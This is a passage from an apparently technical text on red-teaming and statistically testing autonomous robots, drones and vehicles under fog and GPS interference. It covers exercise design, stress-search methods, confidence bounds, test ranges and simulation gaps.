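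Opponents can also cooperate. In *A Multi-Agent Security Testbed for the Analysis of Attacks and Defenses*, Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2024) simulated a car that shares information with roadside sensors mounted 15 metres above the street. A central computer merges all their reports. This normally protects against one faulty sensor, because the others contradict it, but opponents who coordinate can make several sensors report the same false object. The researchers tested both independent and coordinated opponents and concluded that ordinary merging software leaves such systems dangerously vulnerable. Their testbed replays recorded sensor data, so the car can't change course. It can therefore show that the system registered a false object, but not whether the car would have swerved.

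### An exercise from planning to retest

In late June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, held a four-day trial near Fort Wainwright, Alaska. Five companies brought drones and radio prototypes, and an Army unit tried to jam them. The account of the trial by C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, shows why several steps of a red-team exercise matter.

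Planners first decide what the opponent knows and what equipment, budget and time it has. A passer-by who has watched the delivery robot for an afternoon would attack it differently from a former employee with a copy of its software. If the red team succeeds only with the software, the developer may decide that protecting the software is enough, but the developer needs to change the robot if an afternoon of watching is enough to attack it successfully.

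The planners then set the rules for the test. For the delivery robot, these might ban interference with public phone networks, cap the robot's speed and keep everyone without a role out of the area. Anyone on site should be able to stop a run. Radio tests in the United States also need approval under the rules of the Pentagon, the aviation regulator and the communications regulator. A real opponent would ignore all these limits, so the planners should record which attacks the rules excluded.

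Referees should work for neither the developer nor the red team. The two have opposing interests in whether the robot fails, so they may disagree about whether a robot that stopped for 40 seconds in a crossing has failed. The referees define failure before the first run and keep the log.

The first runs take place without interference. In Alaska, companies struggled to follow their routes and track targets, partly because of the jamming and partly because their technology was less mature than expected. Most were flying outside a laboratory for the first time. Without baseline flights, the testers could easily have blamed the jamming for all of these problems.

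The red team's equipment needs a baseline as well, since a drone that keeps flying near an ineffective jammer hasn't been shown to resist jamming. Much of the Army unit's jamming equipment was more than 20 years old and had less effect than DIU had hoped, because modern radios can change frequency to avoid interference. The unit had more success by the end of the second day, partly because the testers had switched their attention from control links to satellite navigation.

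The team then makes the test harder in stages. It might delay the robot's video link by half a second, then by two seconds, then repeat the longer delay in fog, and finally time the delay to coincide with a crossing. If the team used everything at once, the robot would probably fail on the first run, and nobody would know which problem it couldn't handle.

During every run, the referees record the red team's actions alongside the robot's sensor data, its decisions and video from external cameras. All these records need a shared clock that doesn't rely on satellite signals. Many devices take their time from satellites, so false signals could corrupt the timestamps in the robot's log when they matter most.

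To diagnose a failure, the team repeats the run several times, removing a different stress each time. Suppose the robot stopped in the road in fog, with a delayed link and a low sun. If it still fails without the low sun but crosses safely when either the fog or the delay is removed, the failure requires both fog and delay.

After the developer repairs the fault, the team repeats the attack that caused it. It also repeats the baseline test, because a robot that now stops at the slightest uncertainty could withstand the attack but would be useless for deliveries. The red team then attacks again, knowing how the repair works. DIU wanted to see whether companies could return the next day with a better solution, and several made progress by the fourth day. An overnight fix shows that the engineers can work quickly, but it leaves them little time to check what else the fix changed.

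### Scripted and adaptive red teams

An adaptive red team chooses each attack after seeing how the system handled the last one, whereas a scripted team carries out a fixed list of attacks at fixed times.

| | Scripted red team | Adaptive red team |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Even across the listed conditions, none outside them | Deep around weaknesses, with large gaps elsewhere |
| Repeatability | High, if the equipment is stable | Low, because the team learns during the test |
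| Cost | Mostly preparation; repeats are cheap | Skilled people for every exercise |
| Best use | Comparing products or software versions | Finding unfamiliar failures |

Testing every combination of stresses takes much longer with each stress added. A scripted test with five kinds of stress, each at four strengths, has 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. At 10 minutes a run, covering them all once takes about 171 hours, even without varying the timing. An adaptive team can skip most of these runs, but it may also skip one that would have exposed an important failure.

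The US Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* describes RNEE, a device that makes scripted tests easier to repeat. The Army placed it inside an infantry division's communications network during an exercise called Ivy Mass. RNEE disrupts data within the network as jamming would, but without transmitting interference. It currently imitates the loss of satellite internet and of 4G and 5G phone service. Engineers can use it to apply exactly the same disruption to two versions of a system, but it can't generate new kinds of disruption.

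Armies can create an adaptive opponent by inviting people with recent experience. In April and May 2026, about 3,500 American soldiers trained in Hohenfels, Germany, against a formation that included Ukrainian drone operators. Homeland Security Newswire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Ukrainians outperformed the Americans. The exercise tested soldiers more than autonomous machines. The soldiers also did not face a scripted opponent for comparison, so the result could reflect the Ukrainians' four and a half years of practice more than their adaptation during the exercise.

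Outsiders also played the opponent in the second round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, at Fort Carson in Colorado. 24 Kanal's *Украинские силы РЭБ подавляли сигналы дронов на военной базе США*, a Ukrainian news report based on a company's own account, reports that Phantom Defense and two other firms filled this role. Phantom Defense brought jammers, video interception equipment, and software to coordinate them. By this account, some drones in that round faced jamming. The company hasn't published how many drones it stopped or which models.

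Using an adaptive team to rank products creates a fairness problem. A team that attacks one robot on Monday will have better ideas when it attacks another on Thursday. Organisers can vary the order or bring in fresh teams, but a fixed script is simpler for ranking.

### Adaptive stress testing

Computers can try far more combinations of disturbances than any team in the field. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first used on collision-avoidance software for aircraft, searches a simulation for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. If the search ignored probability, it might find that the robot crashes when thick fog, a dead sensor and a fallen tree all arrive in the same second, which is too unlikely to be worth a developer's time to fix.

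Let *xₜ* be the disturbance at step *t*, *p*(*xₜ*) its probability, and *E* the set of outcomes that count as failures. Over *T* steps, the search chooses the disturbances that maximise

*p*(*x₁*) × *p*(*x₂*) × … × *p*(*x_T*), on condition that the run ends in *E*

In more detailed models, each probability depends on what has happened so far. The software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities, because multiplying many small numbers soon gives a result too small to store accurately. To compare runs without a failure, it commonly subtracts a penalty that grows with the robot's distance from the obstacle when it missed, so near misses score higher and guide the search towards a collision.

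For a small example with invented numbers, suppose the delivery robot plans to pass a dark bollard with 1 metre to spare. Visibility starts at 40 metres. The robot hits the bollard if, after two steps, visibility has fallen to 10 metres or less and its position is wrong by at least 1 metre in the direction of the bollard. At each step, the fog and the position error change independently:

| Probability at each step | Fog | Position error |
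|---|---|---|
| 79% | No change | No change |
| 20% | Visibility halves | Grows by 0.5 metres |
| 1% | Visibility drops to a quarter | Grows by 1 metre |

The most likely sequence overall is that nothing changes, with a probability of 0.79⁴, or 39%, but it doesn't cause a collision. Among the sequences that do, these are the main candidates:

| Fog | Position error | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the visibility in both steps | Grows by 0.5 metres in both steps | 0.2⁴ = 0.16% |
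| Halves the visibility in both steps | Grows by 1 metre in the first step only | 0.2² × 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.03% |
| Quarters the visibility in the first step only | Grows by 0.5 metres in both steps | 0.03% |
| Quarters the visibility in the first step only | Grows by 1 metre in the first step only | 0.01² × 0.79² = 0.006% |

The search would return the top row. Four small changes are about 26 times as likely as two large ones, so the developer should start with gradual deterioration, even though a sudden fog bank makes a more dramatic test.

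In this example, 36 of the 81 possible sequences end in a collision. Their combined probability, 0.36%, is the robot's failure rate, rather than the probability in the top row. A computer could check all 81 sequences, but 20 steps would give about 12 billion billion, so practical versions use machine learning to concentrate on the promising ones.

The method suits weather better than opponents. An engineer can estimate from records how often fog thickens, but how often someone will jam a robot during a crossing depends on that person's plans. Engineers can instead replace the probabilities with a measure of the opponent's effort and search for the failure that is easiest to cause. Estimates of effort are uncertain too, and a new cheap device could make them obsolete.

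### A convoy with three GPS faults

In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos search for severe and varied failures instead of probable ones. They tested a simulated military convoy in which the second vehicle uses the Army's Robotics Technology Kernel software to follow a lead vehicle driving a set path.

The test program intercepts the follower's GPS data and can cut it off, shift the reported position by a constant amount, or add an error that grows over time. A genetic algorithm sets when each fault begins, how long it lasts and how large it is. The algorithm scores a group of test cases, combines and slightly alters the best ones to make the next group, and repeats. It also favours variety, since otherwise it could produce hundreds of versions of the same failure.

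Each run receives a severity score that combines measures such as how far the vehicle strayed from its path, how much it exceeded its speed and how jerkily it moved. The program compares each measure with its value in a run without faults. If a follower strays 0.4 metres without faults and 1 metre with them, its deviation has grown by 0.6 metres. A pass-or-fail score would not show this warning sign if the follower completed the route both times.

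The search found several kinds of failure. The convoy developed a large gap, or the follower ran out of time, drifted off the path or finished in poor condition. In the last group of test cases, a constant error of 1.1 metres plus a drift of 0.1 metres per second was enough to cause failure. After 20 seconds, the total error is 3.1 metres, about the width of a traffic lane. Hickey and Vlahopoulos report that the method found many more failure conditions than random changes to the data did.

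The comparison with random changes shows whether the search is worth the effort. But the program altered GPS data after the receiver had produced it, so the study, like the Phoenix drone tests, does not cover how the receiver itself behaves under interference.

### MetAdv and real vehicles

Testers can also link a simulation to a physical vehicle. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform built on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its top layer generates attacks, its middle layer runs the simulated traffic and sensors, and its bottom layer passes control commands to a real vehicle. Testers can start with software alone, then add real equipment, then use a whole car. The platform supports two small laboratory robots and several production cars, including models from Tesla, Xiaomi and XPeng.

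MetAdv builds a dangerous scene in stages. A large language model examines an ordinary traffic scene and chooses a road user whose behaviour could threaten the test car. The platform then adds other vehicles whose movements make a collision more likely, for example by leaving the car less room to escape. Testers can adjust fog, clouds and the position of the sun. The platform can also alter sensor data or the appearance of objects, but the paper describes no attacks on satellite navigation or communications.

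A person in a simulated cockpit or the real car can take over when the system seems to be failing. The platform records these takeovers and, in some set-ups, eye movements and brain activity. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing how often people take over under different attacks. This is a useful measure of how alarming a car's behaviour is, but nervous drivers take over earlier than relaxed ones, so the same people would have to drive in every condition.

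The paper is a three-page demonstration and reports no test results, so it doesn't show that the platform finds more failures than ordinary simulation, or that the failures it finds would occur on a road. Simulated fog also can't wet the real car's lens as real fog can.

### Ranges for tests under interference

Most small companies have nowhere to test under live jamming. In the summer of 2024, DIU began looking for a site for the trial it eventually held in Alaska. Its first choice was Ukraine, where opponents and interference are real, but it could not get the approvals. Other countries had flight and radio restrictions similar to American ones. Remote Alaska had few neighbours to disturb and nearly 21 hours of daylight. In 2025, DIU set up a Range Strike Group to look for more sites and simpler approvals, according to C4ISRNET.

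In June 2026, Dan Driscoll, then Army Secretary, said the US Army would identify at least two American ranges that could imitate the front line in Ukraine, including its electronic warfare (DefenseScoop, 2026). CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing* (2026) gave a timetable of four to six weeks.

On 7 August, the Army opened four ranges in the United States and one in Morocco to private companies, which don't need a government contract to apply. Driscoll promised access within 30 days and said it could previously take 12 to 18 months, according to Associated Press' *Army opens Michigan test range to small companies* (2026). But the U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026) warns that a request doesn't guarantee a company's preferred place or time.

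Access to a range doesn't necessarily include jamming. *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (Sampson, 2026) reports that Dugway in Utah offers tests of long-range weapons, while West Cibola in Arizona accepts only drones and counter-drone systems for now. The Army says its Moroccan range can operate across the full radio spectrum. Camp Grayling in Michigan is the only one of the four American ranges for which the Army's announcement gives the date of an interference event. That event is planned for the week of 13 September and is expected to repeat every quarter.

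Driscoll resigned on 31 August, two weeks before that event (Military Times' *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (2026)). The plan seems to have continued after he left. On 2 November, the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command published an article about its "electromagnetic unreliability events", in the plural.

Michigan also hosts tests that companies can't simply book. From 13 to 24 July, military organisations ran an experiment with radio interference and small unmanned boats, submarines and aircraft around Alpena, according to the State of Michigan (2026). The Army then scheduled soldiers to evaluate drones from 17 companies at Camp Grayling from 7 to 22 November, which required closing about 88 square kilometres of land at the start of the deer-hunting season. Michigan Public's *Camp Grayling to test combat drones. Towns, hunters fear impact on area* (2026)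 describes a family who had camped there every season since 1930 and had to stay away. Local objections may limit how often the Army can repeat such tests, even at a remote range.

These ranges are designed mainly for testing drones and weapons. A delivery-robot company could use them to test how its receiver handles interference, but it would need another site with streets, crossings and tall buildings.

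### SABER and AI-enabled military systems

Jamming attacks a system's inputs, but an opponent can also exploit how its AI interprets them. Researchers have shown that a specially patterned patch can make image-recognition software misidentify an object. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) points out that most such demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could inspect the AI's inner workings. It's uncertain how well the same attacks would work outdoors against a moving vehicle with several sensors.

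DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a model red team for AI-enabled military systems. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says that nobody has fully explored how an opponent could combine different weaknesses to cause real harm in battle (DARPA).

The plan follows many of the steps of an ordinary red-team exercise. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes four months of planning followed by nine months with four exercises. The exercises establish baselines for the red team and the defenders, and include repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles so that the red team can improve.

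DARPA says in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the tested system, to show how much its level of access matters. The team must also consider effects on several sensors at once. A company's question in the same document describes a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. A trick that works on the colour camera may not affect the lidar or thermal camera, so success against one camera in the laboratory may not predict success in the field.

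No results from SABER appear to be public yet. DARPA's programme page still describes the security risks of AI in battlefield systems as "largely unknown". The military may keep detailed findings secret because they would help real opponents, but it could publish general ones, such as how much success rates fell between the laboratory and the field.

### Failures that nobody thought of

Automated search partly addresses the common objection that a red team finds only the failures it can imagine. The algorithm found by trial that 1.1 metres of constant error and a slow drift would together defeat the convoy software, without anyone having to guess the combination.

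But a person chose the three GPS faults that the algorithm could vary. The algorithm couldn't have discovered that the convoy fails when a lens gets wet, because it had no setting for water. The San Francisco blackout is a harder case, because a search could have found the overload only if someone had first thought to include the remote assistants in the simulation.

Outside teams bring experience that the developer lacks. Firefighters, for example, might have thought of the blocked fire engine. But outsiders can still share the developer's blind spots if they trained in the same field. Poor equipment limits them too, as the old jammers did in Alaska.

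If two teams work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of what both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 failure modes and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team rediscovered half of the first team's list, so it probably finds about half of everything. Its 10 findings then suggest a total of about 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16, which leaves about 4 undiscovered. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the number they catch twice. It assumes that every failure is equally easy to find and that the teams don't think alike. In practice, both teams will find the obvious failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 4 is closer to a minimum. The calculation also leaves out failures that neither team had the knowledge or equipment to produce.

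## How many runs, under which conditions, and how they are scored

If a delivery robot crosses a foggy test road 20 times without a mistake, that is still too few runs to rule out a failure rate of one in seven.

### What a set of runs can establish

If the robot fails on a share *p* of its runs, and each run is independent of the others, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95% upper bound, is

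*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

A developer needs 59 runs without a failure to claim 95% reliability with 95% confidence, or 93 runs if one fails. If none of *n* runs fails and *n* is large, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/*n*, so lowering that bound to a tenth takes about ten times as many runs.

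Some sources use a two-sided interval, which allows for errors in both directions and gives a slightly different figure for the same result. After 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, puts the lower bound on the success rate at 83.2%, so the failure rate could be as high as 16.8%. Either a one-sided or a two-sided interval works if the developer states which one it is.

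The ultrasound drone that cleared its foggy course in 18 of 20 flights could have a true failure rate of up to 28%, by the one-sided method. Success rates near 50% are the hardest to estimate precisely. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, 10 trials measure such a rate to within about 30 percentage points, and 100 trials to within about 10.

Comparing two versions of a robot takes even more runs. To reliably distinguish an 80% success rate from a 90% one, a team needs about 200 runs of each version. Larger differences take fewer runs to detect. Karhunen, Hakala and colleagues (2025) flew a drone through two Finnish forests before and after improving its software (*Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system*). At 1 metre per second, its success rate in the denser forest rose from 6 of 15 flights to 15 of 15. Chance alone would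 produce a difference that large less than one time in a thousand. In the other forest it rose from 10 of 15 to 12 of 15, which could easily be luck.

### Runs that share a cause

The formula overstates the evidence if runs influence each other or share a hidden condition. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, gives the example of a robot that does several jobs in a row, each starting from the state the last one left. Counting every job as a separate observation would make the result look more certain than it is.

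Weather has a similar effect. In one series of 15 forest flights, the improved drone swerved to avoid flying leaves 3 times in the first seven flights and 13 times in the last eight. The later flights mostly took place on other days, when the leaves on the ground were dry and the propellers blew them into the air more often.

Suppose testers make 60 runs through fog over six days, ten each day, without a failure. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 5%. In the worst case, something about each day, such as condensation on the lens, decides the outcome of all ten runs. The testers then have only six independent observations, and the bound is 39%. The correct bound is probably between these two, so spreading the 60 runs over 20 days gives stronger evidence than doing them all in one week.

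### Stopping early without cheating

In a sequential test, the team checks the results after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough under a rule it chose in advance. Suppose a developer would accept a robot that fails 5% of the time and reject one that fails 20% of the time. The team tracks how many times more likely the results so far would be at a 20% failure rate than at 5%. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

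They reject the robot if the ratio reaches 19 and accept it if the ratio falls to 1/19, which keeps the chances of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting it to about 5% each. Three failures in the first 10 runs are enough to reject it, and 18 clean runs in a row are enough to accept it. One early failure delays acceptance until at least run 27. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits would need about 50. Acceptance means that a 5% failure rate explains the results much better than a 20% rate, which is a weaker claim than the one 59 clean runs support.

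*Physical AI* reports that testing robot software sequentially can reduce the number of trials by up to 32%. Graded scores can reduce it further because they distinguish a near miss from an easy pass. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) provides a sequential method for such scores. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, puts the reduction at about 45% and cites a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a continuous score.

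These savings depend on following the rule. A developer who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 20 clean runs in a row from almost any robot. A robot that fails 14% of the time would need about 140 runs on average to get there, and it would look excellent in a report that mentioned only the last 20. Restarting is legitimate after a real repair, because the earlier runs tested different software, but the report should still include them.

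*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to get valid confidence intervals from a few real runs and many simulated ones. In a simple version of the idea, a simulator predicts 90% success over thousands of runs. The team repeats 30 of them with the real robot, finds success 10 points lower than the simulator predicted for those 30, and corrects the overall estimate to 80%. Thirty runs give only a rough measure of that correction, so the number of real runs still limits the precision of the estimate.

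### 480 combinations in 20 runs

A modest test plan for the delivery robot might include four levels of visibility, four states of satellite navigation, three states of the data link, two light levels and five scenarios. That makes

4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 480 combinations

Running each one 59 times would take 28,320 runs. At 10 minutes each, that is 590 eight-hour days.

Pairwise testing, a common shortcut, tries every setting at least once with every setting of each other condition. This takes at least 20 runs, because there are 20 pairs of scenario and visibility and each run can cover only one. The plan below uses exactly 20. Each cell is one run and lists the satellite signal, data link and light, in that order. "Jammed" means weak jamming that leaves the receiver working badly, and "lost" means no signal.

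| Scenario | Clear air | 100 m visibility | 50 m visibility | 25 m visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sidewalk | Normal, working, day | Jammed, delayed, night | Lost, dead, day | Spoofed, working, night |
| Road crossing | Jammed, dead, night | Normal, working, day | Spoofed, working, night | Lost, delayed, day |
| Person behind a van | Lost, working, night | Spoofed, dead, day | Normal, delayed, night | Jammed, working, day |
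| Narrow passage | Spoofed, delayed, day | Lost, working, night | Jammed, working, day | Normal, dead, night |
| Waiting at a restaurant | Jammed, delayed, day | Normal, dead, night | Lost, working, night | Spoofed, dead, day |

Pairs of conditions are a sensible target for testing because many failures occur only when two conditions are present together. For this reason, *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated driving tests is adequate, counts pairs of settings as well as single settings.

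But the plan can miss a failure that needs three conditions. In the row for the road crossing, the link is dead only in clear air. If the robot gets stuck only while crossing a road in fog with no link to its supervisor, these 20 runs won't reveal it. Covering every combination of three settings takes at least 80 runs.

Even when the plan tests a pair of conditions, it may do so only once. For example, just one run combines a lost satellite signal with a dead link. If the robot fails 30% of the time under those conditions, it will probably pass that one run, and the problem will go unnoticed. Twenty clean runs give an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate across the plan's whole mix of conditions, not for each combination.

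*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes covering pairs or triples of conditions and adding boundary cases, such as the worst visibility in which the robot is meant to work. It also recommends respecting known orderings of difficulty, such as that a slippery road is never easier than a dry one. Skipping the milder settings on those grounds could miss dangerous cases under interference, since weak jamming was sometimes more dangerous than strong jamming in the Norwegian trials.

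Testers also have to choose the levels. A robot might pass at 50 and 25 metres' visibility but fail at 35, where its software switches from camera to radar. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one remedy, covering combinations of ranges and then drawing random values within each range. There is no agreed way to decide how much coverage is enough, which *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites as an open problem with combinatorial testing.

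### Why a red team's failure rate doesn't apply to the street

Suppose a red team makes the robot fail in 5 of 20 crossings with fog and a dead link. If that combination occurs by chance on one trip in 2,000, it would cause a failure about once in 8,000 trips, so quoting 25% as the robot's failure rate would be wildly wrong. In general, the failure rate in service is

Σ *w*(*c*) *p*(*c*)

where *w*(*c*) is the share of trips made under condition *c* and *p*(*c*) is the failure rate under that condition. Runs chosen by a red team or an automated search say nothing about *w*(*c*).

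Hard tests alone can't establish an overall failure rate, because ordinary trips make up nearly all of the total weight in the formula. If the developer has made only 20 clean runs in ordinary conditions, those trips could still fail up to 14% of the time, which would affect the overall rate far more than the foggy crossings would.

### The 275-million-mile argument

It might seem simpler to drive on real streets, where every condition occurs as often as it should. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a run and applying the zero-failure formula gives

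*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't show that a car is safe enough before it goes on sale. The reasoning has older roots. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points to two similar analyses in aerospace from almost a quarter of a century earlier.

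Waymo's fleet is now far larger than 100 cars. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them in the last three months. At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million in early July. The total was still too low to analyse fatal crashes separately.

One reason is that the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. The Tucson news article *Data* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him. Waymo's crash comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The fleet's software also changed over those miles, so they don't all test the same version.

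Mileage works much better for common events. Waymo reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to March 2026, compared with an estimated 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. Clubic also describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers. It covered 50 million Waymo miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

These comparisons hold only for the conditions in which the cars drove. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND figures, pointed out that the human drivers must face the same range and frequency of conditions. Waymo says its cities have no significant snow. If one mile in a thousand was in dense fog (an invented share), the fleet would have driven about 271,000 foggy miles. Even with no injury crashes in those miles, the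 upper bound on the injury-crash rate would be 11 per million miles, nearly three times the average human rate.

### What to measure

Failures are rare, so testers learn more from each run if they also measure how close the system came to failing. Six measurements cover most of what matters for an autonomous system in fog or under interference.

| Measure | How to score it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
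| Detection distance | Distance at which the system first reports an object and keeps tracking it | A good average can hide a few late detections |
| Position error | True position minus estimated position, sideways and along the path | Averaging over time hides short jumps |
| Time to notice a fault | From the start of the disturbance to the system's response | Leaving out runs in which it never noticed |
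| Correct fallback | Whether it did what the testers had specified for that place | Counting every stop as safe |
| Human interventions | Number, reason and time of each | Supervisors differ in how soon they step in |
| Mission success | Whether it finished the task within set limits | A loose definition of "finished" |

Detection distance means little without stopping distance, so the useful figure is the share of runs in which the robot detected the pedestrian with room to stop. A robot that needs 9 metres to stop and detects pedestrians at 14 metres on average may still hit someone in the two runs out of 20 when it detects them at 7 metres.

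Testers usually report position error as a root mean square, an average that gives extra weight to large errors. A robot that is wrong by 10 centimetres for 59 seconds and by 3 metres for one second has a root mean square error of 40 centimetres, even though the 3-metre error may have put it in the road. Testers should also report the largest error, and how often the true error exceeded the robot's own estimate of its uncertainty.

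If the robot detects spoofing after about 4 seconds in 15 runs and never detects it in 5, an average over the 15 leaves out the failures. A fair report gives both the average detection time and the number of runs in which the robot missed the attack. It also includes false alarms from the undisturbed runs, since a robot that raises the alarm constantly would be scored as detecting every attack.

The definition of success can change a result completely. Karhunen and colleagues counted a flight as successful if the drone reached its goal, or got close and correctly decided that it couldn't reach it. In the denser forest, where the goal was often inside a tree, all 15 slow flights succeeded by this rule. Ten ended with the drone finding no path, and in the other five the software had moved the goal. None of the 15 would have succeeded if the drone had been required to reach the original goal.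 The looser rule is reasonable for a drone that surveys forests, but not for a delivery robot, which fails at its task if it stops near the customer's door and finds no way in.

A single combined score, like the Triage Challenge's points, is convenient for choosing a winner, but developers need the separate measurements to know what to repair.

### Knowing the true position when satellites are jammed

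Outdoor tests often take their ground truth from a precise satellite receiver, which is useless if the testers are jamming it. Without another reference, errors can go unnoticed. The forest drone's own height estimates at the end of two flights differed by 2 centimetres, but photographs showed a real difference of about 30 centimetres.

Optical tracking is the most direct replacement for satellite positioning. A robotic tachymeter, a surveying instrument that follows a reflector and measures its angle and distance, can track a vehicle without a satellite signal. Motion-capture cameras can track vehicles indoors. Both need a clear line of sight, so buildings block them and thick fog can too.

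Testers can also survey fixed markers before the interference begins. Karhunen and colleagues suggest placing markers at the start and end of a route to align the recorded paths of different flights. They also describe matching a drone's laser scans to a detailed scan made from the ground. These methods were meant for forests, where trees block satellite signals. They don't depend on satellite reception during the run, so jamming shouldn't affect them. Matching laser scans would work poorly in dense fog.

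When fog and jamming occur together, a downward-facing camera could read markers painted on the ground. In 25-metre visibility, an image taken from 1 metre away keeps 89% of its contrast. Between markers, a high-grade inertial sensor can estimate the path. With an acceleration error of one hundred-thousandth of gravity, the position estimate would drift by about 18 centimetres in a minute, and the next marker would correct it.

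Some reference systems can still use satellite signals if testers protect them from the interference. A fixed receiver outside the interference's range can confirm that the real signals were normal and supply accurate time by cable. A clock error of a tenth of a second would put the recorded position of a robot moving at 5 metres per second off by half a metre. When testers generate the signals and feed them to the receiver by cable, they already know the true position it should report.

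### What forest-drone studies left out

Measurements are of little use to others unless the test conditions are reported too. Karhunen and colleagues reviewed ten studies that flew autonomous drones in real forests. Only four gave tree density as a number, only four gave a success rate, and only two gave both. The same researcher led those two studies and co-wrote the review. Several of the others described a single successful flight, which on its own can't rule out a failure rate of up to 95%.

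One of the ten studies reported more than ten successful flights at target speeds of up to 6 metres per second, but not whether any others failed. The forest looks sparse in its pictures. Karhunen and colleagues installed the study's published software on their own drone and flew it at a target speed of 2 metres per second among about 1,040 trees per hectare. All three flights failed within 20 metres. The original result may be accurate, but a buyer could not have predicted these failures from it.

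At 1 metre per second, the improved drone succeeded in 12 of 15 runs in the medium forest and all 15 in the dense one. Flying leaves caused all three failures, so tree density alone would not have explained the results either. In a fog test, a wet lens or an unusually reflective target could have a similar effect.

Karhunen and colleagues propose that every study describe the forest in numbers, fly several times at more than one speed, and report success rates, causes of failure, actual speeds and position accuracy. They also ask studies to report collisions that didn't end the flight, which only one of the ten studies had done.

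### A model test record

The record below adapts these proposals to a delivery robot in fog. All the values are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Delivery robot, software version 4.2, standard sensors |
| Question | Does the robot leave the road safely if its data link dies halfway across in fog? |
| Pass rule, set in advance | Fully on the sidewalk within 15 seconds of losing the link, without touching anything |
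| Choice of conditions | One combination, repeated because the robot had failed there before; the result is not a failure rate in service |
| Visibility | Target 50 m; readings beside the crossing between 43 and 58 m |
| Other conditions | Normal satellite signal, link fully cut, night with street lamps, 6°C, wet road; lens misted over in runs 9 to 12 |
| Runs | 26 started, 24 scored, four a day on six days; the fog machine stopped in the other two before the robot moved |
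| Ground truth | Painted markers surveyed to 1 cm, read by a downward camera; total error under 5 cm |
| Detection distance | Pedestrian dummy detected at 7 to 17 m, median 13 m; stopping distance 9 m |
| Position error | Largest sideways error 0.4 m |
| Time to notice the lost link | 0.8 to 1.1 seconds; no false alarms in 10 runs with a working link |
| Mission success and fallback | 21 of 24 runs passed; 95% upper bound on the failure rate 29%, one-sided, if the runs are independent |
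| Failures | Runs 10 and 11: stopped in the road with a misted lens. Run 19: waited in the road for remote help |
| Interventions | Crew moved the robot off the road after each of the three failures |
| Doubts about the result | Two of the three failures happened on the same night, so the runs may not be independent |
| Data available | Robot logs, external video, visibility readings and the two unscored runs |

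## Where laboratory and simulated tests depart from the field

A crew needs about a week to complete two dozen scored runs in fog, so a developer will want to simulate the next thousand. The value of the simulated runs depends on the reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation or the laboratory and how it behaves in the field.

The gap between simulation and the field can mislead a developer in two ways, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) calls false confidence and false alarms. False confidence occurs when the simulated street is easier than the real one, so the robot passes the test and then fails outside. This can put a dangerous robot on the street. False alarms, which waste engineers' time, occur when faults in the simulator make the robot fail in situations it would have handled outside.

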